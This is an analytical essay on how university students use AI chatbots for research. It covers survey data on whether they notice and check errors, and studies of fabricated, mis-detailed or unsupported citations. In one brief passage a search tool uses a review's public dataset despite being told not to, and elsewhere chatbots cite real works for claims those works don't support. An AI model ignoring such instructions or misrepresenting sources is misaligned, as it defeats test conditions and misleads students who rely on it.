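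The survey can't show whether students worry less about false results because chatbots have improved or because students have stopped noticing the errors. HEPI polled different students each year and did not ask them why they had stopped worrying. Asking the same students every year how often they found errors, how often they checked and whether they knew the rules would help to separate the two explanations.

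Students' worries ranked differently in another large British survey. Gow and Illingworth (2026), in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…*, gathered over 7,000 responses and found that students' biggest reasons for not using AI were distrust of its accuracy and wanting to do the work themselves. According to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026), the later research paper covers seven universities, and 32% of the students did not use AI for their studies, whereas only 5% in HEPI's 2026 survey had not used it for any of the purposes listed. People who avoid chatbots may well trust them less, so the mix of students could explain part of the difference in ranking. The researchers may also have offered students a different list of reasons.

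Students also still fear being accused. YouGov surveyed over 2,300 UK students for Studiosity, which sells study support to universities, and 75% were anxious about AI detectors (FE News, *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face 'AI Detector Anxiety'*, 2026). This is compatible with HEPI's 42%, because HEPI asked only about reasons for using AI less, and students can worry about detectors whether or not they use AI. One HEPI respondent who had never used AI to write an assignment described a "constant worry" about detectors.

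### What students use chatbots for

In HEPI's 2026 survey, 94% of students had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Many of them used it for research:

- 49% had asked it to summarise an article.
- 40% had asked it to suggest ideas for research.
- 36% had used it to search the internet.

HEPI also asked students how they combine AI with traditional sources, which it defined as webpages, textbooks, lecture notes and course materials. Of these students, 37% leaned towards AI, 34% leaned towards traditional sources and 29% used both equally. Only 8% mostly used AI and rarely opened anything else. About seven in ten used AI at least once a week to find or understand traditional sources.

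A student has to read the article to catch a mistake in a summary, which is the work the summary was meant to save. One student told HEPI that AI had improved university life because "I don’t have to spend as long reading textbooks". It would be hard to persuade this student to check summaries against the originals.

Chatbots are more likely to invent references when students ask them for sources. One student was grateful to AI for supplying many sources for essays, which had previously taken hours to find online. In HEPI's 2025 survey, some students who described other uses of AI mentioned compiling references for essays. HEPI did not list this use as an answer option, so its figures don't show how common it is.

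Students outside Britain also commonly use AI to look for information. Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) collected 27,284 responses from students in 35 countries, although far fewer students answered some questions. Among 8,422 students who used AI for learning, 58% used it to search for information, more than for any other purpose. Overall, 88% of students used AI for learning, but only 65% did in the United States and Canada, so British figures of 94% or 95% should not be taken as typical.

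### Do students know that chatbots make errors?

In HEPI's first survey, in November 2023, 35% of students who had used generative AI did not know how often it produced hallucinations (Freeman, 2024, *Provide or punish?*). Freeman suggested that they might not have used it enough to judge, or that they were not trying to verify its answers.

A year later the share who didn't know had fallen to 12%, and Freeman concluded that students now understood the tools much better. They probably did, but two changes to the survey make the size of the improvement uncertain. HEPI had switched polling companies and broadened its definition of a hallucination from "entirely made-up facts, statistics or citations" in 2023 to false results in 2024. A student who had never noticed an invented citation might still have seen many wrong answers.

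The other answers are also hard to interpret. In the 2025 survey, 39% of users said their tools rarely produced hallucinations and 30% said they did so quite often. A student who answered "rarely" might have looked up a hundred references and found two bad ones, or might never have looked up any.

The polling company Opinium questioned 1,000 students in Great Britain in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Of the 899 who used AI, 37% had encountered factual errors in AI content they used, and 31% made-up sources, quotes or statistics. 45% called the problems they had had with AI content moderate or serious, and 40% called them a minor inconvenience.

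These percentages are probably too low, because students can report only the errors they noticed. A careful student will find more invented references than a careless one who uses the same chatbot equally often. A rise in the 31% figure next year could mean that chatbots have got worse or that students have got better at checking.

The wording of the question also makes a big difference. Windows Central's *From ChatGPT to cheating* describes a YouGov poll in which 47% of UK students who used AI for study said they often noticed hallucinations. King's got lower figures when it asked whether students had ever encountered particular kinds of error, although "ever" should produce higher figures than "often". Students in the YouGov poll may have counted any bad answer as a hallucination. Both surveys show that errors are a familiar problem, but neither is a good measure of how often chatbots are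 wrong.

In *The use and usefulness of GenAI in higher education* (2026), Chung et al. surveyed over 8,000 students at four Australian universities and found that they had low trust in the factual accuracy of AI but were confident that they could manage it as a support tool. Times Higher Education reports that in the British survey modelled on this one, 51% of students who used AI had a negative view of its accuracy, while 76% felt confident that they could write prompts well enough to get the result they wanted.

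### How often students say they check

King's asked students who used AI how often they checked or verified its output before using it, and gave checking original sources or references as an example. Their answers were:

| Answer | Students who use AI |
|---|---|
| Always | 15% |
| Usually | 28% |
| Sometimes | 37% |
| Rarely | 15% |
| Never | 4% |

Among students, 43% said they usually or always checked, compared with 44% of workers who used AI. Workers were more likely than students to say they never checked (10% to 4%).

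If "usually" means three times out of four, "sometimes" two times out of five, and "rarely" one time in ten, the average student would check about half of the AI output they use. A student who checked each of the five references in our example with a probability of one half would catch both invented ones only about a quarter of the time. The true figure depends on what students mean by these words, but even fairly conscientious students would miss many invented references.

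Students probably check less often than they report. Most people know they are supposed to verify a chatbot's answers, and respondents often exaggerate their good habits. The question also doesn't distinguish looking up a title from reading the article.

The Digital Education Council asked students which statement best described their ability to assess AI content. Half chose a statement that AI may be inaccurate and that verifying it is important. Another 30% said they systematically evaluated AI output for qualities such as accuracy and bias, and 15% chose a more advanced statement about auditing an AI's reasoning and comparing models. Six percent reported little or no understanding.

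The answers don't fully support the Council's conclusion that students know the risks but "struggle with evaluation". Students could choose only one statement, so a student who checks important claims, but not systematically, would probably have chosen the first. Students who chose the statement about systematic evaluation may have been describing what they can do rather than what they do every time.

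Faculty rate their own checking of AI output only slightly higher than students rate theirs. Among faculty, 36% said they evaluated AI output systematically and 12% chose the more advanced statement, a total of 48%, compared with 45% of students. If these self-assessments are accurate, many lecturers would need training before they could teach students to check it.

Students seem to take rules about permission more seriously than advice about checking. In the British survey reported by Times Higher Education, 67% of students who use AI said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to, while 43% of those King's surveyed said they usually or always check. The comparison is rough, because the surveys reached different students and people may lie more about cheating than about checking. But the difference makes sense, because a student who ignores a ban risks an accusation,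 while skipping a check usually goes unpunished.

### Which messages reached students?

In HEPI's 2025 survey, 80% of students agreed that their university had a clear policy on using generative AI in assessments, but only 36% said it had given them support to improve their AI skills. Freeman concluded that universities considered cheating a more pressing concern than developing those skills.

The two percentages support the view that plagiarism came first, but they compare rules with training and only indirectly compare plagiarism with factual error. "AI skills" can include writing prompts or analysing data as well as spotting an invented reference, and a clear assessment policy might also tell students to verify their sources.

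Future Campus' *40% cheat, 91% worried about being caught for AI use*, on the first results of the survey by Chung and colleagues, reports that 91% of the Australian students surveyed were worried about breaking university rules on AI. Chung et al. report that most students learned about the tools informally and by themselves rather than from university resources.

In the Digital Education Council's survey, 57% of students lacked clear guidance from their instructors on AI in assessments. HEPI asked about the university's policy, while the Council asked whether instructors explained it, so a student could be satisfied with one and not the other. In King's College London's survey, 33% of students said their university encouraged them to use AI, 35% said it discouraged them, and 26% said it had given no clear guidance.

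The training figures are the best survey evidence for the view that universities left checking to students. The Council found that 76% of students had never taken part in AI literacy training at their institution. When asked which AI skills they still wanted to develop, 51% chose critically evaluating and fact-checking AI output. This was the most popular answer, ahead of writing better prompts. Many students apparently know they should check AI output and want to be taught how.

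The 76% who had not attended training includes 47% who did not know of any and 29% who knew about it but had not gone, so universities are not wholly to blame. Some of the 47% may also have overlooked courses their university offered. The question was about AI literacy in general, so the remaining 24% may have attended sessions that did not cover references.

In Britain, the share of students who thought staff were well equipped to support them with generative AI rose from 18% in HEPI's first survey to 42% a year later. In the 2026 survey, which used a different question, 48% said teaching staff were helping them develop AI skills for their future careers. That figure doesn't continue the earlier trend, and a lecturer could help with career skills without discussing false answers from chatbots. In the Council's survey, only 29% of students worldwide thought their instructors were well equipped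 to guide them on AI, and 17% thought so in the United States and Canada.

Stephenson and Armstrong report that the share of students whose university provides AI tools also rose quickly, from 9% to 23% and then to 38% over the three surveys, though Freeman's own report gave 26% for the middle year. Students most often named ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether they meant a version their university paid for or one they were only allowed to use. Either way, a student can get an account without learning how to check the chatbot's output.

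Aston University, in Birmingham, has tried to combine the two. Its students must pass training in four "Power Skills", one of which is AI and digital skills, and each course builds the training into its curriculum. The training covers the history of AI and includes reflective tasks for each discipline. Because it is compulsory, it can reach students who don't read library guides or attend workshops. To help with invented references, though, it would need to include practice in tracing references.

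In HEPI's first report, Freeman advised universities to teach students how to use AI effectively where it has benefits, and how to check the quality of what it produces. Two years later, Stephenson and Armstrong again recommended teaching critical evaluation, as part of a wider set of AI skills. They also wanted universities to provide the tools that courses require, which would suit Kortext, the survey's sponsor. That is a reason for some caution about the recommendation on tools, but it has no obvious bearing on how many students worry about false results.

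### Watching students work

Students' own accounts can make very different habits sound alike. One of HEPI's respondents said that AI summarised dense readings and left more time for critical analysis. Another said, "I’m not using my brain at all." Stephenson and Armstrong presented these as a striking contrast. Paul Vincent Smith, commenting on their report, passed on a colleague's reaction that the first "just sounds like a fancy version of the second". Stephenson replied that this was a good challenge. Settling the question would require knowing whether the first student ever compared a summary with the reading.

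An experiment with medical students, which Stephenson and Armstrong describe as a case study, shows why this matters. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London and three other universities gave students virtual patients to diagnose, under four conditions:

- the cases alone
- the cases with feedback from lecturers
- the cases with support from an AI tool and no feedback
- the cases with AI support and feedback from both the tool and the lecturers

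Students with both AI support and human feedback did best. Those with only the AI scored lowest and were the most confident. Rakesh Patel, one of the researchers, compared this to giving learners a powerful sports car before they have learned to drive. He said these students relied too heavily on the tool and missed important details, such as when an AI was trained mostly on data from patients in the Global North.

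The experiment measured how well students diagnosed, rather than how well they checked references, and the case study doesn't give the number of students or the size of the differences. It also used a specialised medical tool, so the results may not apply to students using ChatGPT for essays. Even so, the most confident students in the experiment were those who most needed help, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which students say they are confident about managing AI.

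The result also gives some support for teaching students rather than warning them. Lecturers' feedback shows students where they relied on a wrong answer, which a general warning that AI makes mistakes can't do.

A similar experiment could measure directly whether students check a chatbot's references. Researchers could ask students to write a paragraph using a chatbot's answer with five references, two of them invented and one real but cited for a claim it doesn't support. A screen recording would show who searched for the titles and who opened the articles. The researchers could also ask the students how often they usually check, and compare their answers with the recordings to see how far to trust a figure like King's 43%.

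The same task could show whether library instruction works. Half the students, chosen at random, would attend a workshop on tracing references before the task, and the other half would attend it afterwards. Repeating the task a month later, without mentioning the workshop, would be a more useful test, because many students can find an invented reference when a librarian has just told them to look for one, but they also need to do it when working alone close to a deadline.

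## Whether warnings written in 2023 fit the chatbots of 2026

In 2023, the warnings in early library guides were mainly about references to works that did not exist. Chatbots that search the web now invent far fewer references than ChatGPT did then, so students have less reason to worry about this error. But these chatbots still often get the details of a real work wrong, cite it for something it doesn't say, or miss much of the relevant literature.

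### The error rates of 2023

8bitlibrarian (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT in spring 2023 for ten scholarly articles on each of ten topics and looked up all 100. Only 34 of the references were genuine. ChatGPT had invented 55, and the other 11 mixed real and false details, such as a real title with the wrong journal. The number of genuine references varied widely by topic, from eight out of ten on fashion and identity to none on Afghan refugees settling in Canada after the US withdrawal.

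Walters and Wilder found a similar figure in a peer-reviewed study from the same year. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), they had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, so a student's risk of citing an invented source already depended heavily on the model.

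Newer models did not always do better. *Hallucitation in Scientific Writing* (Oladokun, Enakrire and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with the later 4o on questions about librarianship. Version 3.5 often made up whole sources, while 4o made subtler mistakes, such as naming the wrong journal for an article. But 4o also gave more references to works that did not exist (51.8% against 42.9%), and the two versions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

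### Chatbots that don't search

A chatbot without search writes references from what it learned in training, and in 2026 it still often gets them wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. In 55.4% of the responses, the title matched no paper in four large indexes. Many of the models were old or small, but the rate was still 35.3% for the five released in 2026.

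This test was hard because in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a published fabrication, so the models had no real reference to recover. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, declined to answer about half the time, saying it could not supply reliable details, which is much better for a student than a false reference. It invented 21% of the references it did give.

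Models do better when they have more freedom to choose which references to give. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They could verify 78.3% of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8% when the model worked longer before answering. The share of references with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, though a few of those may exist but be hard to find.

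Naser's own test of ten models without search found that they invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate and did worse than its predecessor. All ten invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work, probably because they had seen less about recent papers in training.

### What search changes

In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested five search tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). They asked the tools to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", which names a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, and compared the results with a published review of 102 such articles. The tools named 120 articles, counting repeats, and all of them existed.

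That sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%. The researchers also excluded a search by a sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, because it had used the review's public dataset despite being told not to. That search returned a nonexistent article with the DOI of an unrelated paper.

Chatbots also seem more likely to invent references when asked for longer lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested several tools on cardiology topics and found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%, all of them after the eleventh place. Nine were on an emerging topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. A student who needs 20 sources may therefore do better to ask several narrow questions than to request one long list.

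Ordinary use may be riskier than these searches suggest. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the chatbot's default version on orthopaedic guidelines and found that it invented 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%). A chatbot that can search doesn't always do so. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that GPT-5 skipped the search for 12% of well-known papers, although it usually got their details right from memory.

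In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, mostly from 2025, for computer science references. The models invented between 14% and 95% of the references, and turning on search made no consistent difference. The tools in the Spanish plume test planned and ran many searches before answering, so how a chatbot searches probably matters as much as whether it can search.

More searching does not always make a chatbot's links more reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web links that ten older search-enabled models gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive, which suggests that they had never existed. The rate was 10.7% for "deep research" tools, which run many searches to write a long report, and 4.8% for chatbots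 with ordinary search. A false link does not prove that the cited work was invented, since a chatbot can give a wrong address for a real article.

### Real works with wrong details

Rao and Callison-Burch gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of each of 931 papers and asked for a complete reference. All the papers were real, so the test did not measure how often the models invent papers. Of the references, 50.9% were correct in every field. The models got 92.7% of the fields right for famous papers but 65% for recent ones, where they got the page numbers right 41% of the time.

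*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) shows that a chatbot can produce a poor bibliography even when it invents few references. ChatGPT-4o invented only one physics reference, but 76% of its references had details that did not match the real paper. ChatGPT Deep Research invented none and got 78% entirely right.

Many of these mistakes are harmless, since a reader can find an article despite a wrong page number, but wrong authors matter more. Topaz and colleagues tested models without search and found that when the models cited a real paper with a working identifier, they listed its authors correctly only about half the time. They usually gave the correct first author and made up the rest. A student who copies such a reference denies credit to the real co-authors, which is a problem of attribution as well as accuracy.

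Ordinary software can correct most of these errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their references using records retrieved by a lookup program, the share of entirely correct references rose to 78.3%.

### Real works that don't support the claim

The most worrying results concern whether sources support the claims they are cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links to web pages. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them.

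These figures may be too harsh. The researchers used another AI model, calibrated against human review, to judge the claims, and it counted uncertain cases as unsupported. They also treated each link as the source for all the unlinked sentences before it in a passage, though it may have been intended for only some of them. The reports cited general web pages, so the rates for journal articles could differ.

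When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a student who only glanced at them would not have noticed the unsupported claims.

Chatbots can also make errors in quotations when they have the full text. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked each to write a synthesis. NotebookLM used two direct quotations. It attributed one to an article when the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript, and it gave the wrong page for the other. Claude quoted extensively, and every quotation the researchers checked was accurate.

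### Works the chatbot misses

An accurate bibliography can still misrepresent the research. The best of the five tools in the Spanish plume test found 42 of the 102 articles, and the worst found seven. Together the tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

Much of this was due to access. After one of the researchers signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Students who use a chatbot without such access will tend to find only articles that are free to read.

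Models without search have a different bias, which is that the real works they cite tend to be famous. Half of the real works cited by the most accurate model in Naser's test had more than 1,000 citations. Yin found signs of the same bias in published papers that contained invented references, where the real references also leaned towards prominent authors.

The table gives a 2026 rate for each kind of error made by chatbots with search. The tests used different tasks and models, so the rates are not directly comparable.

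| Error | Measured rate | Source | Would a quick catalogue search catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | None of 120 articles named | Al Kalbani and colleagues | Usually |
| Its details are wrong | 49% of references | Rao and Callison-Burch | Only if the student compares every detail |
| It does not support the claim | 23% to 61% of claims | Onweller and colleagues | No, the student has to read it |
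| The selection is skewed | 59% to 93% of relevant articles missed | Al Kalbani and colleagues | No, the missing works are not on the list |

A quick search is therefore best at catching invented references, the error that has become rarest. It can still mislead, because invented references also appear in Google Scholar, as Ojala noted in Information Today.

### Unchecked references in print

Fabricated references have become more common in published biomedical papers since 2023, even if chatbots with search invent fewer of them. Maxim Topaz, who led an audit of about 2.5 million of these papers, discussed it with the Chinese journalist 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The audit found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

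Yin estimates that invented references had reached 0.27% of all references in a sample of biomedical papers by August 2025. With about 51 references per paper, that would be roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times Topaz's figure. The estimates probably differ because Topaz's team identified individual fabrications, while Yin measured how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. The true number is uncertain, but both audits found a steep rise.

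An invented reference in print suggests that the author also left real references unchecked. If a chatbot invents one reference in ten and an author copies its whole list, each invented reference comes with nine real ones that the author may not have opened either. As chatbots improve, the number of real references per invented one rises, so a fall in invented references would not prove that authors were checking more. Yin found invented references spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few, which fits this kind of copying.

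Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers. Of those who wrote papers, 41.5% admitted copying ready-made references without checking them, and of those who reviewed papers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly. Peer review doesn't seem to catch many of the errors. Yin looked up the published versions of biology preprints that contained invented references, and 85.3% of those references were still there.

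### Which guidance changed

Some library pages have changed little. Rasmussen University's *Why does generative AI produce fake references?* was last updated in February 2024 and had not changed by September 2025. It quotes three studies from 2023, one of which found that only 7% of 115 references were both authentic and accurate. Searching for the title in Google Scholar, the library's own search or Google, as the page advises, still exposes most invented references. But the page gives no advice on checking whether an article that does exist supports the essay.

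The San Diego State page by Maguire, updated in April 2026, does not distinguish chatbots that search from those that don't. Its claim that better questions won't solve the problem is still true, since no way of asking has eliminated errors. But students could benefit from knowing that search, shorter lists and more established topics seem to reduce the risk of errors.

Other organisations did revise their advice. The Modern Language Association's 2025 revision says more about the sources a chatbot has used, and the European Commission's 2026 guidelines tell researchers to check the content of summaries as well as the sources. These additions fit chatbots that find real works but misreport what they say.

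The University of Bath made the sharpest change. It originally did not count a failure to fact-check as misconduct, but later treated negligent misrepresentation as fabrication. It became stricter even as the best chatbots were inventing fewer references, which is understandable because the problem was well known by 2026.

More universities are licensing chatbots, which allows them to give more specific guidance. A library writing about "AI" in general has to cover everything from a small model without search to a deep research tool. A university that has chosen one product can tell students whether the product searches by default, whether it can reach the library's subscriptions, and which errors to look for.

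Students at Glasgow Caledonian wanted their university to assess a tool's hallucination rate before buying it. That rate could be misleading on its own, because a tool that never invented an article could still misreport half of what it cited.

### Is blanket distrust still good advice?

In 2023 the Duke librarians told readers not to ask ChatGPT for a list of sources, which made sense when it invented about half of them. That advice now looks too strict for a good chatbot with search. A student who has heard that chatbots make up sources, then checks ten and finds that they all exist, may decide that the library is out of date and ignore the rest of its advice.

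Better tools can also do some of the checking. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch found that giving GPT-5.1 a program that tests links cut its share of dead links from 16% to 0.6%. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5, when it could search legal databases and the web repeatedly, caught every nonexistent citation in a test set and 84% of the citations that misrepresented a case. These figures don't show how often it wrongly flagged a good citation. The older models that Xu and colleagues asked to judge references were right only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, so students can't rely on every chatbot to check citations.

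The opposing argument is that rare errors are harder to notice. Suppose a student spot-checks three references from a list of 20. If the chatbot invents 55% of its references, as ChatGPT did in the librarian's test, the student has about a 91% chance of finding at least one invention. At ChatGPT-5's rate of 7%, that chance falls to about 20%, but the full list has a 77% chance of containing at least one. The student would probably conclude that the list was sound and submit it.

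Correct answers can also make bad references more convincing to someone who checks only the answers. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior trainee on an orthopaedic exam, but one-third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some given with correct answers.

Even experts can miss a chatbot's false citations. Topaz told 林 that the idea for the audit came from a commentary he had polished with a chatbot. He knew about hallucinations and had checked the citations, but the chatbot had added a false one, which a journal editor questioned. This is one anecdote, and none of these studies measured whether people check less as errors become rarer.

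Both arguments are compatible with using a chatbot to find sources, provided the student then reads them. The student in the opening case, using a good chatbot with search in 2026, would probably get five works that exist. If the rates Onweller and colleagues found for web pages also applied to journal articles, between one and three of the five would not support the sentences citing them, and searching the library catalogue would not reveal this because it would find all five.
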